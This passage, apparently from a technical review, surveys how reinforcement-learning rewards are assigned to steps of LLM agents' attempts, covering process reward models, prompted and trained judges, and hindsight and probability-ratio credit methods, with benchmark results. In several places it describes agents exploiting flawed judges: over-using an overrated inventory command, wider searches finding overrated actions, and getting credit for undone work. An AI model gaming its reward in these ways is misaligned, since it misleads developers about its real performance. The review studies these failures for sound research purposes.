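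InversePRM's success rate reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 73.9% and 85.8% for AgentPRM. An agent that only imitated the same demonstrations reached 63.4%. Choudhury argues that the imitator did worse because it struggles to recover once it strays from what the expert did, while InversePRM lets the agent practise in the environment and correct its mistakes.

Choudhury calls InversePRM more sample-efficient than AgentPRM, but 10,000 attempts by an expert are much harder to obtain than 10,000 by the agent. By the second round, the two methods differed by about one game. The classifier could also learn differences of style that are unrelated to completing the task, such as how the expert words its reasoning.

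### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues use the name AgentPRM for a separate method. They want a judge to capture both promise, the chance of success after a step, and progress, the change in that chance since the step before. Their judge outputs a single number $M_t$ for step $t$, and its loss has a term for each:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\right]^2$$

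Suppose the targets for two consecutive steps are 0.5 and 0.7. One judge predicts 0.6 for both steps, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.8. Both judges are off by 0.1 at each step, so the first term is the same for both. With β = 1, the second term adds a penalty of 0.04 for the first judge, because it predicts no improvement when the targets rise by 0.2. The second term adds no penalty for the other judge, which predicts the improvement correctly.

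To explain why promise is not enough, Xi and colleagues describe an agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, even though leaving takes it further from its target. The example does not really support their point, because an accurate estimate of the chance of success would already give the login step a high score. A better argument for the second term is that it helps imperfect judges compare neighbouring steps more accurately. Results did get worse when the team removed the term.

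They also avoid sampling continuations from every step. The policy makes 16 complete attempts at each task, and the judge learns from targets that combine the final outcome with its own current predictions for later steps, a technique called temporal-difference learning. This took fewer sampled tokens than sampling continuations and gave better results.

Most of the tests use the judge to guide a search. At each step, the program tries eight next actions from each of eight partial attempts and keeps the eight most promising results. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a 3-billion-parameter agent reached 76.0% with this judge, 54.5% with a judge that estimated only promise, 57.0% with an outcome reward model, and 46.0% with no search. On BabyAI, a grid world, the first two judges were practically tied, at 89.8% and 89.1%.

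Widening the search can also lower success. When a smaller agent searched WebShop with an outcome reward model, widening the search from two by two to eight by eight cut success from 19.5% to 8.0%. A wider search has more chances to find something that the judge overrates, so this is probably the same failure as in Choudhury's long training run, even though this experiment didn't train the policy. With Xi and colleagues' own judge, results improved as the search widened. They also used their judge as a reward in reinforcement learning on two tasks, where it gave steadier gains than the other judges, but this was a small test alongside the search experiments.

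### Checklists for websites

Search that tries several actions and keeps the best result works in a simulator that can return to an earlier state. On a real website, an agent cannot book eight flights and keep the best one, as Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) observe in *WEB-SHEPHERD*. They trained a judge, Web-Shepherd, to compare actions before the agent takes them.

To create its training data, annotators took a three-hour course, wrote tasks for real websites and demonstrated how to do them. Ten reviewers checked the results. GPT-4o then turned each task into a checklist of subgoals. For the negative examples, the team sampled other actions from several models at each step and used rules to filter out those that might also have worked. This gave about 40,000 pairs, each with a good action and a bad one.

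Given a new task, Web-Shepherd writes a checklist. For each candidate action, it then writes feedback and assesses whether each item is done, in progress or not done. An item's score is the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the action's reward is the average of the item scores. If one of four items is certainly done, one is certainly in progress and two are certainly not done, the reward is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

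The team also built a benchmark, WebRewardBench, in which a judge must pick the demonstrated action out of five. On tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd was right at every step in 85% of attempts, compared with 15% for GPT-4o using the same kind of checklist. This part of the benchmark has only 69 steps. In a more practical test, a GPT-4o-mini agent proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one the judge scored highest. The agent completed 34.5% of 165 tasks with Web-Shepherd as the judge, 24.2% with GPT-4o-mini as its own judge, and 23.6% with no judge.

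The most frequent errors included low scores for scrolling down a page when the next screen would have shown the answer, and checklists that assumed a site had a filter when it did not. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported a more serious weakness, using a larger benchmark of 1,150 steps from four sources. Web-Shepherd ranked the right action above all four alternatives 73.7% of the time on Mind2Web, the collection that had supplied its training sites. On WorkArena, which covers office software, it did so 25.5% of the time, not far above the 20% expected from random picking.

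| Judge | Average over the four sources |
|---|---|
| WebArbiter (7 billion parameters) | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 56.9% |
| Web-Shepherd (8 billion parameters) | 43.3% |

These results reverse the ranking of Web-Shepherd and the prompted models, probably in part because Zhang, Tang and colleagues asked the prompted models to choose between actions, which is easier than scoring each one. WebArbiter learned from the same data collection as Web-Shepherd, but it works out principles for each task instead of using a checklist. It scored 70.2% on WorkArena, so the data were not the main obstacle to transfer. Neither team has used its judge as a reward for training an agent, and both leave that to future work.

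### Three judges compared

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to build a judge by having each judge pick the best of five complete attempts by an 8-billion-parameter agent. The first judge learned from a tree search, in which the agent tried several actions from each state and played on to the end, and the search averaged the results that followed each step. The second learned only from final results, and its step scores came from how training had shifted its probabilities. The third was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model with a prompt. Across nine kinds of task, the agent averaged 61.5 with the tree-search judge, 54.7 with the second judge and 52.1 with the prompted model, compared with 52.7 for a single attempt with no judge.

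The prompted model therefore did not help, but it was small, and a much stronger one might have done better. The trained judge also transferred well. Although it had learned from only three of the nine tasks, it raised the score on BabyAI from 52.1 to 70.6 and on a maze from 52 to 80. It also raised a 70-billion-parameter agent's score from 62.4 to 74.9, although all the judge's training data came from the smaller agent. On a set of planning problems, however, it lowered the smaller agent's score from 37.7 to 33.3. Xia and colleagues used the judge only to select among attempts, so none of these agents could learn its weaknesses.

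### What a judge can learn when successes are rare

A judge that learns from outcomes depends on the same successes that are missing when rewards are sparse.

| Method | Source of the labels | If every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury's AgentPRM | Outcomes of the agent's attempts | Every target is 0 |
| Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM | Outcomes of the agent's attempts | The outcomes give no sign of which steps were better |
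| AgentRM with tree search | Outcomes or partial scores from the environment | Only partial scores can separate the steps |
| InversePRM | Expert demonstrations | Labels still available |
| Web-Shepherd | Annotators' demonstrations and GPT-4o's checklists | Labels still available |

If the agent never succeeds, the first method trains the judge to predict 0 for everything, which is no more useful than GRPO's zero advantages. If the agent succeeds on even a few tasks, the judge can learn from them that reproducing a bug before editing the code tends to lead to success, and then give credit for that step in a task where every attempt failed. Under GRPO, those failed attempts would still get zero advantages. AgentRM's results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that a judge can transfer what it learns in this way, but Web-Shepherd's results on office software show that the transfer can also fail.

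The experiments give little evidence of how few successes are enough. In 10,000 attempts, there would be about 6,500 successes at the 64.9% success rate of Choudhury's starting policy, but only about 50 at the 0.5% that Hou and colleagues measured on their medium repair tasks. All three outcome-based methods began by fine-tuning the agent on example attempts, so in practice they needed demonstrations as well. Partial scores from the environment may also help. Xia and colleagues found that a judge trained only on ALFWorld did relatively poorly, and suggest that this is because ALFWorld reports only success or failure, while their other two training tasks report how much the agent completed.

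Human labels avoid the problem but are very expensive for long attempts. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) argues that the agents most in need of step scores are also the hardest to build judges for, so it computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge but reduces the number of labels. The judge writes out its reasoning, marks every step and predicts the outcome, and they train it with outcome labels alone. With 3,200 labelled attempts, a 4-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 score of 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, higher than every other trained judge they compared. Training still requires examples of both success and failure.

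Most recently, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) challenged the idea of training a judge at all. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, they asked an existing model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, whether each step had made progress. Their agent, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, initially succeeded in only 7.6% of ALFWorld games. In the first round of training, every attempt failed in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. Adding the judge's answers to GRPO's advantages raised final success on ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0%, averaged over three runs.

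WebShop needed an extra correction because the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product. Buying therefore got low scores and searching got high ones, and rewarding those scores directly would have taught the agent to browse without buying. The team avoided this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. A judge trained on the agent's own failures could easily acquire the same bias.

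## The case for asking a language model to judge

Many developers use an existing model as the judge, as Fan, Zheng and colleagues did, but have it score whole attempts. They describe good work in plain language, show a capable general model what the agent did, and use the model's answer as the reward.

Asking a language model to judge is most appealing where nobody has a verifier. No test suite exists for planning a weekend trip or summarising a dispute, as one might for repairing a software library. Even when a program could check the result, somebody has to write it. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, needed more than 116 hand-written checks. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a tension between making rewards reliable and scaling them to many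 tasks. Supporters of prompted judges expect that tension to ease as models improve, because a developer can swap in a better model without collecting new labels or writing new code.

### How a judgement becomes a reward

Suppose the developer of the repair agent has no hidden tests for the Dask bug. After each attempt, a program assembles a prompt containing the bug report, the agent's edits, the output of the commands it ran, and a rubric. The prompt may also include the fix that the library's maintainers accepted, as a reference answer. For the repair that changed the chunk size from zero to one, a competent judge might answer as follows:

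| Criterion | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reproduced the reported error | Yes | 1 |
| The reported case now works | Yes | 1 |
| The fix also covers other code that calls the shared function | No | 0 |
| Existing behaviour is unchanged | Yes | 1 |

A few lines of code turn these answers into a number, 3/4 = 0.75. In GRPO, that number becomes the attempt's reward $r_i$, either alone or added to a test result, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. If the other seven attempts reproduced the error and broke nothing but fixed nothing, each scores 0.5. The Dask repair then gets an advantage of +2.65, and the others get −0.38.

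Outcome rewards would have produced no update from this group. But a lone correct repair would also get +2.65, because GRPO's normalisation scales up small differences in reward. Training therefore reinforces the incomplete edit as strongly as it would a correct one. If the developer instead asked only whether the bug is fixed, an accurate judge would give all eight attempts 0, and there would again be no update.

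Some developers use success only to choose which attempts to train on. *WebGym* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. This raised the agent's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9%.

### Whole attempts, single steps or rankings

Scoring a whole attempt takes one call to the judge, or eight calls for a group of eight attempts, and the judge's input includes how the attempt ended. But a single score for the Dask repair cannot distinguish the sensible first 20 steps from the bad edit.

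A judge that scores each step may need many calls. Scoring eight attempts of 84 steps each would take 672 separate calls, though a developer can also ask for marks on every step of an attempt in one long call. Scoring a step is also harder than deciding whether a repair works, which is a matter of fact. The value of opening a particular file, for example, depends on what the agent would have done otherwise.

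The third option is to show the judge all eight attempts and ask for a ranking, which avoids the need for a consistent scale. If the program converts the ranks into evenly spaced scores, the advantages run from +1.53 for the best attempt to −1.53 for the worst, whether the attempts are all good or all worthless. Ranking guarantees an update even when every attempt fails, but the update is only as good as the ordering, and ranking eight equally bad attempts adds pure noise. The prompt also gets long. Comparing the attempts in pairs shortens each prompt but takes 28 calls.

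### Judges for web and phone agents

Most early work on agents judged each attempt as a whole. In *WILBUR* (2024), a prompted model estimated a web agent's success from its attempt and final answer. The system used these estimates to collect examples for the agent to consult later.

In *DigiRL* (2024), Bai, Zhou and colleagues used verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro as rewards to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones. The judge's prompt included a few example attempts with human verdicts, and its answer gave the agent a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each attempt. The judge's verdicts differed from people's by 2.8% on average. The agent reached a success rate of 67.2%, compared with 17.7% for training on human demonstrations alone and 57.8% for an earlier method that imitated successful attempts.

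They also showed why a judge is useful on the real web. After three days of training, they froze one copy of the agent and let another keep learning from new attempts over the following week. The frozen copy gradually got worse as websites and apps changed, while the other performed about as well as before. Hand-written checks tied to the layout of those pages would also have needed repairs.

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the prompted judge with a trained one. The team needed many more tasks than WebArena provided, so they had GPT-4o write variations on tasks the agent had failed. The new tasks had no checking programs, so the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to judge attempts at them. Most of its 12,200 training examples were attempts by web agents trained with several methods. The labels came from the original tasks' checking programs, which the team adapted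 when they reworded a task or changed a product or place name.

The judge reads the instruction, the list of past actions and the final web page. It leaves out earlier pages because their code would not fit in its context. It must answer YES or NO, and the program compares the probabilities of the two words:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{YES}) > P(\text{NO}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

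This judge was correct about 80% of the time, against 71–73% for prompted GPT-4 judges. Over eight rounds of new tasks, it helped raise an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate to 42.4% on 165 test tasks, compared with 4.8% for the untrained model and 20.6% for the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations. A reward that is wrong about one time in five can evidently still double an agent's success rate. The judge was not enough by itself. The agent reached only 23.0% when it just imitated the better attempts from the first round, and its performance got worse over time without the store of past successes that it kept relearning.

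Developers have since adopted the design. The technical report for *AutoGLM* (2024), a family of agents for phones and browsers, names WebRL as the agents' training method. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses WebRL's YES-or-NO instructions word for word for its outcome judge.

### Judges that gather evidence

A judge that sees only the final screen can miss the result. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may fill in a table correctly and then return to the home screen. Showing the judge every screen takes more compute to process and gives it more material that can mislead it.

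Dai and colleagues check the device itself. When an agent has finished a task such as taking two photos, a general model infers what should now be true and writes a probing task, here to find the new photos. A second agent, the evaluator, carries out this task in the live app. It then summarises both agents' records as short claims. The general model discards irrelevant claims, looks for agreement or contradiction among the rest, and judges whether the original task succeeded.

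In one example, an agent had to move a note called shy_king_copy.md to another folder. It did so and returned to the original folder, which also contained a file called final_shy_king_copy.md. A judge that read the record took the similar name as a sign that the move had failed, but the evaluator opened the destination folder and found the note.

Across more than 3,000 attempts, ProRe's average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read records. Each judgement cost about $0.06. When an agent called V-Droid could retry a task until ProRe accepted an attempt, its success rate rose from 56.5% to 67.2%, about four points higher than with other judges. Dai and colleagues have not yet used these verdicts to train an agent.

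Experiments with different models as planner and final judge test the hope that judges will improve as models do. On one set of attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 93.1% accurate, well above the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 87.7%. But GPT-5 was 86.2% accurate, hardly better than the much older GPT-4o at 85.0%. A newer model is therefore not necessarily a much better judge, at least with a prompt written before it came out.

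Probing works only while the environment is still as the agent left it, and the developer may have shut it down before the judging starts. SmartSnap therefore makes the agent collect the proof. After finishing the task, the agent can take extra actions, such as opening a list that shows the expense it has just entered. It then submits the numbers of the steps that prove its success, and a program retrieves the recorded actions and the screens that followed, so the agent cannot invent evidence.

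DeepSeek-R1 judges the submission three times, and the attempt counts as successful if at least two verdicts are positive. Relevant evidence earns 0.2, even if it shows that the task failed, and success earns another 0.8. Small penalties discourage long submissions. If all eight attempts in a group fail but four submit relevant evidence, the rewards still differ, so GRPO has a training signal. Leaving aside the penalties, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. This teaches the agent to find the right part of an app before it can complete the task there.

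Cai and colleagues tested the method on AndroidLab, a benchmark of 138 phone tasks. The success rates were:

| Model | Prompted only | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

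The headline gain of 26 points is measured from the prompted model. Most of it came from fine-tuning on stronger models' attempts, and reinforcement learning added between 0.3 and 9.4 points. Another language model did the final scoring, and no agent in the comparison was trained with a judge that read whole attempts, so it is hard to say how much the agent's choice of evidence contributed.

The design also has a gap, because the judge must assume that anything missing from the evidence did not happen. This rule stops an agent from getting credit for work it never proved, but it also lets an agent get credit if it completes the task, accidentally undoes it and submits only the earlier screen.

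### Judges that change during training

The judges in DigiRL and SmartSnap stay the same while the agent learns, so if a judge consistently overrates some action, the agent has time to learn to favor that action. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported this problem in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, where they let an agent judge itself.

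MISE has the agent look back over a finished attempt and mark each of its actions +1 (useful) or −1 (not useful). It then adds these marks to the sparse score from the environment. In a text game about cooking a meal, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model overrated the command that lists what the player is carrying, marking it as useful 81% of the time. The command made up 8.5% of the agent's actions before training and 24.3% after training on the uncalibrated marks.

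MISE counters this with a second reward, which applies to the self-evaluation itself:

$$r_C = 2\,\text{clip}\big(1.2 - 2\,|p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{self}}|,\ 0,\ 1\big) - 1$$

Here $p_{\text{real}}$ is the share of the available points that the agent scored, $p_{\text{self}}$ is the share of its actions that it marked as useful, and clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. If the agent scores 70% of the points and marks 70% of its actions as useful, the calibration reward is +1. If it marks 90% instead, the reward falls to +0.6. Because the same model plays and judges, this training changes both its play and its judgement.

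With calibration, the share of inventory checks fell to 14.3%, and the agent succeeded on 34.7% of validation games. Its success rate was 28.5% with uncalibrated self-evaluation, 27.9% when trained on the game's score alone and 21.7% before training. Nearly all the benefit of self-evaluation therefore came from tying the model's marks to the real score. Yao and colleagues' claim that their agents match GPT-4o on validation tasks holds only in some settings. The trained Llama model beat GPT-4o on a set of science tasks, but GPT-4o did better on the cooking games, scoring 43.7%.

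The formula assumes that the share of useful actions should roughly match the share of points, which is doubtful when rewards are very sparse. An agent that takes 19 good actions and fails on the twentieth may score zero. It then gets the full calibration reward only if it marks no more than 10% of its actions as useful, so it learns to mark good actions as not useful. This is less of a problem in the cooking game, which gives points for partial progress, than it would be in software repair.

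Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, use a looser link between step scores and results. Their judge is a separate model that writes three criteria for each step after reading what came before. An early search might have to target the right person, and a final answer might need support from the retrieved text. The judge scores each criterion from −1 to 1, and the average is the step's score $s_t$. GPT-5.4 supplies example criteria and scores to get it started. During training, the judge learns from the agent's latest attempts by minimising

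$$\left(\sum_t s_t - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is 1 if the agent's final answer was right and 0 otherwise. A KL penalty keeps the criteria readable, since the judge could otherwise fill them with any text that made the scores easier to fit.

The team tested this on questions that take several searches to answer, such as when the university that employed a certain professor was founded. They used three sets of questions and two small models. The share of exact answers on HotpotQA, one of the sets, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was:

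| Reward | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer (two methods) | 39.4% and 41.0% |
| Fixed rubric for each question, unchanging judge (RaR) | 38.0% |
| New rubric for each attempt, unchanging judge (CARMO) | 34.8% |
| Rubrics updated during training, unchanging judge (RLER) | 32.2% |
| ARCO | 42.8% |

A rubric does not automatically improve on an outcome reward. The three methods with a fixed judge scored below both outcome-only methods in most of the six combinations of model and question set. ARCO came first in all six, but by just 1.4 to 2.8 points over the better outcome-only method. On 500 test questions, 1.4 points is seven questions. ARCO's consistent lead is encouraging, but these tasks allow at most six searches and are far shorter than a software repair.

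It is also unclear why ARCO helps. Its algorithm credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onward. If the scores add up exactly to $R$, that sum equals $R$ minus the scores of the earlier steps. Like potential-based bonuses, a perfectly fitted judge could therefore reduce noise but give the updates no direction when every attempt fails. ARCO's gain must come from lower noise, from the judge's errors in fitting the sum, or from luck. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 4 billion, so a large judge was unnecessary.

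### Can a judge teach an agent as capable as itself?

Supporters of language-model judges argue, against sceptics, that a model can grade a bug fix it could not have written, because checking is often easier than doing. Dai and colleagues have some of the best evidence for this in agents. On AndroidLab, the agent V-Droid completed 27.5% of the ordinary tasks but 65.9% of the probing tasks, which check outcomes and took about half as many steps. To check whether a file is gone, an agent only has to reach the right folder, while deleting it requires getting every step right. V-Droid also served as the evaluator for its own attempts, and the verdicts were 93.1% accurate, but it had help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which planned the checks and made the final decision.

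A judge can also have information that the agent lacked. If the prompt included the maintainers' fix, the judge of the Dask repair would not need to find the fault itself, because the fix shows that the maintainers changed the shared function. The judge could also run the code, as ProRe's evaluator opens the app. Even a judge with no tools has a record of how the attempt ended, and MISE tries to use this advantage. But MISE's uncalibrated marks suggest that hindsight alone may be of little use, and in Li and Shi's experiments, training on a model's own critique left the agent with no successes.

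The reply is weakest where rewards are sparsest. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad attempts. If the agent succeeds in 27.5% of its attempts, about 77% of the attempts the judge accepts are real successes, and learning from them should help. If the agent succeeds in only 0.5%, as Hou and colleagues' starting model did on medium repair tasks, about 4% of the accepted attempts are real successes. The agent would then learn mostly from failures the judge had accepted, unless a reference answer or a live check let the judge reject nearly all failures.

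## The case for relying on outcomes

If nearly everything a judge accepts is a failure, a developer may prefer to do without the judge. On this view, the agent should earn reward only for results that a verifier has confirmed, and the developer should deal with sparse rewards another way. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained with GRPO. A program checked answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code on test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, covered only format, such as putting the reasoning between the right tags. With these rewards and no demonstrations, a first version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

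### Why DeepSeek-AI rejected step judges

DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models early on and gave them up. One reason, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. This problem matters less for agents, whose work divides naturally into turns, each ending with an action and a response from the environment.

Deciding whether a step is correct is also hard, because models may label steps badly and people cannot label enough of them. This objection does apply to agents. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) favour training on steps, but in *Save the Good Prefix* they describe step scores as often noisy and hard to evaluate, which is why recent benchmarks only ask a judge to find the first wrong step. Even the first wrong step may be unclear in an agent's attempt, since the agent can go back and undo a mistake.

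DeepSeek-AI's last objection is that a policy inevitably learns to exploit a learned judge, and that retraining the judge takes more computing and complicates the whole process. *Stop Summation* (2025) also reports exploitation and collapsed training with step judges on reasoning tasks. But "inevitably" is too strong, because although Choudhury's agent got worse in one long run with a single judge, it kept improving in the main experiment, where each round used a new judge. DeepSeek-AI's claim rests on its experience, not a controlled comparison. DeepSeek-AI also grants that step judges are good at picking the best of several answers and might yet work in training.

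DeepSeek-AI uses the true outcome wherever a program can check it and relies on judges for other tasks, a narrower position than its reputation suggests. When it trained the full R1 model, a trained reward model scored answers to open-ended requests. DeepSeek-AI used this reward model only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer use could lead the policy to exploit it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the same division. Programs and test cases score work that is easy to check, and a judge with a rubric scores the rest. The policy itself is now the judge, and it learns to judge and to do the tasks together.

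R1-Zero's success is also weaker evidence about agents than it may seem, because its large gains in competition mathematics barely carried over to repairing software. It solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built from the same base.

### Making successes less rare

R1-Zero had plenty of successes to learn from. If a model solves 15.6% of problems and all are equally hard, only about 7% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. DeepSeek-AI had first tried the same training on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but these did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Outcome rewards work best on a model that can already do the task sometimes, and developers have several ways to get a weaker model to that point.

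The most direct way to find successes when they are rare is to make more attempts. Hou and colleagues' starting model solved 0.5% of medium repair tasks. At that rate, a group of 8 attempts has a 4% chance of containing a success, a group of 64 has a 27% chance, and it takes about 460 attempts to reach 90%. R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all. But each of those attempts was a single answer, while a software repair takes dozens of actions in a running environment.

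Developers can also drop the groups in which every attempt earns the same reward and draw replacements, as DAPO does. With a 0.5% success rate, collecting 32 useful groups of eight takes about 6,500 attempts.

A curriculum, which starts with easier tasks, can take much less compute. For an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.8, cutting the task from 20 steps to 5 lowers the share of groups of eight attempts with no success from 91% to 4%. Practice on short tasks may then make each step reliable enough for long ones. But tasks of intermediate difficulty can be hard to find. Hou and colleagues' model solved nearly all the easy repairs and almost none of the others, so sorting them by difficulty would have left it little to learn from. A developer can generate new tasks instead, but Qi and colleagues' generated web tasks came without checking programs, so they had to train a judge.

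Finally, the agent can imitate demonstrations before reinforcement learning starts. Raising the success rate from 0.5% to 5% this way lowers the share of groups with no success from 96% to 66%. For a small model, good demonstrations can help more than extensive reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model on outcomes for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% just by imitating examples generated with R1. Demonstrations require a person or a stronger model that can already do the task.

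### Comparing actions taken from the same state

More successes do not show which steps caused them. Several methods try to infer this from the outcomes. The simplest is GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025. It finds states that several attempts in a group passed through and compares what followed each action taken there.

Suppose that in four of eight attempts at a household chore, the agent stands in the same kitchen with the same dirty mug. In two it goes to the sink and later succeeds, and in the other two it opens the fridge and later fails. Among these four, going to the sink gets a step advantage of +1 and opening the fridge gets −1. GiGPO adds this step advantage to the usual advantage for the whole attempt, using only observed outcomes and no trained judge. Choudhury's AgentPRM also averages later outcomes, but then trains a judge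 to predict that average in states the agent has not visited.

GiGPO requires states to repeat exactly, which they often do in ALFWorld's small rooms. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, quote ALFWorld success rates of 90.8% for GiGPO and 77.6% for GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. On a visual version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, found practically no difference between the two methods (85.9% against 85.6%). They could not apply GiGPO at all to open-ended conversation. Software repair has much the same problem, because two attempts are in different states as soon as they edit a file differently.

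### Credit in hindsight

Tan and colleagues' own method, HCAPO, does not need repeated states. It starts from a question about an attempt that succeeded: how much likelier does an action look now that the result is known? Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the policy's probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$ the probability of that action among attempts that went on to succeed. By Bayes' rule,

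$$\rho = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

If the agent opens a drawer in 20% of all attempts from some state but in 40% of the successful ones, ρ is 2, which means opening the drawer doubles the chance of success. An action that makes no difference has a ρ of 1.

A 2019 version of this idea trained a separate model to estimate $h$. HCAPO instead uses the policy itself, putting the successful result into the prompt and computing the probability the policy now assigns to each action it took. This takes one pass over the finished text, without generating any more, and accounts for only 8.3% of training time. HCAPO then divides each score by the average score over the attempt. If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their ratios are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. It multiplies each ratio by the attempt's discounted reward,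 normalises the results, and adds them to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts, it sets any negative hindsight term to zero so that a low score cannot become a penalty.

Dividing by the attempt's average is a weak point of HCAPO. Under Bayes' rule, the divisor should be the probability of the same action without hindsight. Tan and colleagues consider that probability intractable, although ordinary training already computes the probability of every token the agent writes. Dividing by the average instead compares different steps with each other. If the agent presses the only button on a page, the exact ratio is 1, because it would have pressed the button without hindsight too. HCAPO gives that step a high ratio only because it was predictable.

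The results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three runs, were nevertheless good:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised HCAPO to 96.9% on ALFWorld. In the shopping task, the trained agent took about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Without the spreading, HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between runs, and Tan and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. These results support giving credit to steps, but they don't show that using hindsight to do so works better than comparing repeated states.

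### The ratio of two models' probabilities

Another family of methods assigns credit to individual steps by comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning. If training has made an action more probable, the action was presumably useful. Under an idealised form of training, this comparison gives the action's exact advantage.

Consider one state. Let $Q(a)$ be the reward the agent can expect after action $a$, less any later KL penalties. Training with a KL penalty of weight β looks for the probabilities π that maximise

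$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = Q(a) - \beta \log Z$$

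The last term is the same for every action. It equals the maximum of the whole objective, which is the value $V$ of the state. The log-ratio on the left is therefore $Q(a) - V$, the advantage of the action.

Suppose the repair agent can either reproduce a bug first, which leads to success 60% of the time, or start editing at once, which does so 20% of the time. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, β is 0.2, and there are no later penalties.

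| | Reproduce the bug | Edit at once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, $Q$ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability before training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after training | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| β × log-ratio | +0.11 | −0.29 |

We can calculate that reproducing the bug is worth 0.4 more than editing immediately using only β and the two sets of probabilities, without seeing any rewards.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* calls this quantity the progress advantage and proves that the result holds even when the environment's replies are partly random. Earlier work had used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, which works only if the replies are predictable. The paper computes the ratio from pairs of published models, before and after reinforcement learning, and uses it to choose among eight finished attempts. Over four benchmarks, this gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model a success rate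 of 62.1%, compared with 54.7% expected from a random choice and 54.9% with the best of three trained judges.

The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum, which outsiders can seldom check. It also assumes that they have the right reference model. In a controlled test on Sokoban, using the true reference model selected a successful attempt from 128 every time, while using a similar but wrong one beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. The paper does not use the progress advantage to train an agent. Doing so with the same model would be partly circular, since the ratio reflects only what the model has already learned in training.

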